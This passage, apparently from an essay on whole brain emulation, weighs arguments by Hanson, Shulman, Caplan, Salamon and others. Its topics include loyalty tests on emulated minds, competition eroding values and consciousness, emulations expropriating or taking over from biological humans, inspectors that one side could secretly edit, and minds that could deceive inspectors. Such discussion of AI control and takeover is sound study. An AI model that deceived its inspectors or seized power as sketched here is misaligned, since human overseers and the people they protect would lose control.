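| The leader can trust members | Through staged tests and restarts | Also by changing motives directly |
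| One mind masters every trade | Unlikely, so the clan keeps separate specialists | Possible, if designers can merge minds |
| Rival powers inspect each other | Possible, with joint teams that forget what they saw | Harder, if one side can secretly edit its inspectors |
| A clan keeps increasing its productivity | Only until it employs the best people and methods | For as long as designers find improvements |

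Shulman's proposal to check loyalty by observing the emulation's software falls somewhere in between. Observation doesn't change the emulation, but the observer has to be able to recognize disloyalty in a network of simulated neurons. If Hanson is right that brains will stay opaque, the observer won't be able to. An observer who could recognize disloyalty might soon be able to edit loyalty too.

### Whether competition would remove enjoyment and consciousness

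If nobody forms a singleton, competition continues. Shulman cites Bostrom's warning in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) that unrestrained competition could largely remove happiness, humour and conscious experience from the future.

Bostrom imagines that people upload themselves and engineers later learn to separate the uploads' mental abilities into modules. A firm could then combine the best language module with the best arithmetic module instead of running a whole person. The most efficient combinations might not be conscious. In his other scenario, the workers may still be conscious, but they do nothing but work, because play, music and friendship no longer help anyone compete.

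Emulations could be made to work without play with little redesign. In Alexander's example, an employer comes close to this by giving one emulation the holidays and making her thousand copies do the work. Every copy can still enjoy a joke, and if the clan became rica or a government limited competition, its members could go back to playing music. Editing could remove the ability to enjoy such things, but even that loss would be reversible as long as someone kept the original saved states and was willing to run them.

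Removing consciousness would be much harder. A designer would have to find a mind that cost less to run and did the same work without whatever makes people conscious. Some philosophers think consciousness is part of the processing that lets people plan and report their own thoughts, in which case no such mind may be possible. If they are wrong, competition could eliminate consciousness without anyone noticing, because a client can check whether a contract is sound but not whether the lawyer felt anything while drafting it. Distillation might do this sooner than Bostrom's modules, because developers would check only what the smaller network does, not what it experiences.

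Shulman thinks competition could force even careful clans to adopt changes that raise productivity but might also cause insanity or alter their values. Suppose each change has an independent 1% chance of destroying something valuable that no test detects. A clan that adopts 100 such changes has about a 63% chance of at least one loss. A clan that refuses them all keeps its values but may go out of business. It could lose its customers quickly, because a new mind is a file that the owners of existing computers could switch to overnight.

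Competition could also waste resources even if nobody redesigned the emulations. Shulman cites Hanson's earlier work on space colonisation, in which the colonists who spread fastest claim most of the territory. After many rounds of selection, colonists might use nearly all the resources they find to travel further instead of to support lives worth living. A few people extremely devoted to expansion could start this, and their descendants might be too scattered for any government to stop them. Shulman therefore thinks emulations would try to form a singleton before they dispersed.

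A singleton of unaltered copies would at least have rulers with human values. But these might be the values of a single person, and some humans have enjoyed power and cruelty.

### What biological humans could expect

Hanson hopes that biological humans will become the retirees of the new economy. He suggests that emulations may be reluctant to rob or kill them if both groups share legal, financial and political systems, and if many emulations have personal ties to humans.

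Caplan's objection, which Hanson reproduces in *Caplan on Age of Em*, is that a calendar year gives emulations a very long time to change their minds. Suppose each generation of emulations has only a 0.5% chance of expropriating humanity. If 100 generations pass in a calendar year, the chance that one of them does it is

1 − 0.995^100 ≈ 39%

which Caplan rounds to 40%. Hanson answered that he had offered only "a reasonable hope", and that he can say little about what happens after the year or two of his forecast.

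Caplan's arithmetic is right, but the result depends on what counts as a separate risk. If emulations run at 1,000 times human speed, 100 generations a year means one every ten subjective years. The table compares his calculation with three others.

| Assumption | Risk in one year | Risk in two years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% per generation, 100 generations a year | 39% | 63% |
| 0.5% per generation, a generation every 30 subjective years | 15% | 28% |
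| 0.5% each time the economy doubles, 12 doublings a year | 6% | 11% |
| 100 generations a year, with an even chance that the risk is either zero or 1% per generation | 32% | 43% |

The third row would make sense if economic upheaval, rather than the passage of subjective time, leads people to seize property. The last row allows for lasting differences between societies, since some institutions may protect owners well in every generation. Henry VIII's government took the English monasteries' land within a few years in the 1530s, but it let many Oxford and Cambridge colleges keep theirs, and a few of these have now owned land for more than 700 years. Speed affects the risk even more than these assumptions do. At the fivefold speed predicted in the 2026 memo, a calendar year would contain only a sixth of a 30-year generation, and the risk would be less than 0.1%.

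Humans could also lose much of their position through legal means. In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Hanson estimates that the share of income humans control will slowly fall. If humans spent 5% of their assets during each doubling while emulations reinvested everything, human assets would fall by about 70% relative to emulations' assets over 24 doublings. Caplan replies that humans would keep all the wealth because emulations would own nothing.

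That reply weakens the case for Hanson's hope. If most emulations are effectively slaves, as Caplan (2016) expects, they would not benefit from property law and would have no reason of their own to defend it. Biological humans would then have to rely on the slaves' docility, and firms might have to edit their workers to make them docile enough. Until firms succeeded, humans would own a large population of fast, human-like minds with good reasons to hate their owners.

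Unaltered copies would probably keep their personal ties longer. A copy started from the lawyer's original scan still remembers her sister as someone she saw last week, even if the clan is a thousand subjective years old. A copy that has trained for decades as a specialist remembers the sister less vividly, and a designed mind may have no memory of human relatives at all. Designers could in principle make emulations care more about biological humans than any copied person does, but a firm that selects for productive work has no reason to pay for that.

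### Choosing the first people to scan

Shulman suggests that humanity might do best to shape the character of early emulations by carefully selecting, testing and cultivating them. If people with good values formed the first superorganisms, the singleton that followed might have good values too.

In *Uploading Brain into Computer*, Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy (2018) give a more detailed plan for the selection, which they compare to deciding what sort of god to have. They want volunteers between 21 and 65 who are contented, compassionate and more interested in other people's welfare than in power. They would exclude anyone with a conviction for violent crime, a significant brain injury or certain psychiatric diagnoses. The project would advertise worldwide and give applicants long, deliberately tedious questionnaires. The finalists would then live with one another and the researchers for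 as long as the project could afford. The plan is partly modeled on NASA's selection of the first astronauts.

Some of Feygin and colleagues' selection criteria conflict. They bar members of the research team and their relatives, who might feel pressure to volunteer, but they also want the first emulation to be an expert in AI research. They would prefer to upload a whole team of AI safety researchers at once, so that one rogue emulation could do less harm. If the first scans destroy the brain, as Hanson expects, few healthy and contented people are likely to volunteer. Those who do may be unusually tolerant of risk, which is a drawback in someone who will decide whether to experiment on her own mind.

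Months of observation would also reveal little about how applicants would behave with great power, particularly because they would know that researchers were watching. Shulman's tests on copies would be more informative. The project could scan 100 volunteers, give each emulation apparent control over a simulated country, and see which ones abused that power.

This could be a terrible way to treat the emulations. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, describe an imaginary emulation called Emma, whose makers combine the scans of thousands of people. Whenever she makes an undesirable choice in a test, they erase her memory, adjust her brain and test her again. They often trick her into thinking she has escaped, and they give her an aversion to reflecting on her own values. One stage lasts about 10 million subjective years, which take just under two calendar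 years. Bradley and Saad identify ten ways this treatment plausibly wrongs her, and conclude that developers should delay creating minds like Emma until they can resolve these problems. They leave open the possibility of an ethical method.

If the person chosen were good, nobody would need to brainwash her, which would avoid some of what happens to Emma. A volunteer could also consent to tests and restarts before her scan. Her copies would still live through the deception, though, and one of them might withdraw her original's consent.

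Careful selection has a lasting effect only if the people chosen stay much as they were and nobody else can start a less scrupulous clan. In 2008 Hanson expected the leading group to be at most about a year ahead. A one-year lead would give its emulations 1,000 subjective years to establish themselves at the speed he usually assumes, but only five at the speed the memo assumes. After that, the plan would need enforceable limits on editing emulations and on whom other groups could scan.

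### Using emulations to build safe AI

Emulations might also help humanity build other kinds of AI safely. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Shulman, Salamon argues that emulations are a relatively known quantity because they start with human values. If the leader in an arms race developed emulations first, the emulations could use that lead to work on safety. She notes that the United States had a nuclear bomb four years before any other country. A four-year lead would be 4,000 subjective years for emulations running at 1,000 times human speed, and 20 for those running at five times human speed.

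To these researchers, ordinary computers would seem slow. Salamon considers this helpful because the researchers could keep better track of the AI programs they were testing. Faster computers would also speed up the researchers, so the programs would not outpace them. But slow computers would limit how much the researchers could learn by experiment. If training an AI took one calendar month, they would wait 83 subjective years for the result, and they could complete only 48 such runs in sequence during the four-year lead. They would gain most in work that needs little computing, such as mathematics and careful argument.

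Salamon warns that emulation is "not a stable state". If human researchers can design AGI, emulated ones can design it faster, so emulations would lead to AGI unless somebody stopped the research. In the meantime, competition could change the emulations' values. They might try to enhance themselves, but she says edited brains could quickly become inhuman.

The plan therefore requires unaltered copies to remain in charge for what they experience as a long time, though perhaps for only a few calendar years. While the leading group stays ahead, it has to control editing only in its own laboratories. Once a rival catches up, the leading group needs an agreement that covers both groups.

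Salamon was least certain whether anyone could make emulation come first. Better computers, scans and neuroscience would also speed up brain-like AI. A funder might support scanning rather than cell models, on the theory that AI designers can do little with a map of the brain without such models. But engineers might train artificial networks on recordings of brain activity long before anyone emulates a whole person.

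With AI now far ahead of emulation, Salamon's other suggestion is more plausible. A limited AI system could build emulations, which would supervise the design of more capable AI. The humans in charge would have to trust the limited system to copy people faithfully, because if it made the emulated researchers slightly too trusting of AI, even their friends might never notice.

### Imitating a person, and the rival who doesn't

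Some writers on AI safety propose training a network to imitate one person so closely that it becomes, in effect, her emulation, instead of waiting for brain scans. At first the network would also receive recordings of her brain activity, which make her next action much easier to predict. Developers would then supply older and older recordings, so that the network had to reproduce more of her thinking itself. They would train it from scratch instead of starting with a large existing model, so a failed version probably wouldn't be much cleverer than she is. Supporters expect a typical emulation to care at least a little about the person it copies, and to protect that person if it became powerful.

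Like the distilled lawyer, the result may match the original in familiar situations but differ in unfamiliar ones, such as controlling a government. Even a faithful copy would change if it ran for centuries.

In open competition, a company that ran only human-like emulations would probably lose to one that was willing to drop any part of the human design that got in its way. The second company could, for example, give its minds a working memory of a million items, compared with about seven for humans, and let them split up and recombine.

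Supporters of imitation reply that governments could ban reckless changes, or that careful companies could start with most of the resources and learn to improve their emulations safely. A large head start would help. Suppose careful companies own 99% of the hardware, refuse to run their rivals' minds, and double their hardware every year, while reckless companies triple theirs. The reckless ones would catch up after about 11 years. If the careful companies found safe improvements that reduced their rivals' growth advantage to 5% a year, catching up would take 94 years. Eleven years is a long time for fast emulations to look for such improvements. But if their rivals kept any growth advantage, the careful companies would eventually need a law to protect them.

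Shulman's joint inspection teams could enforce that law, as long as every party trusted the inspectors to be unaltered. The teams would have to start before any company designed minds clever enough to deceive them, which could happen within a year or two of the first cheap copies.
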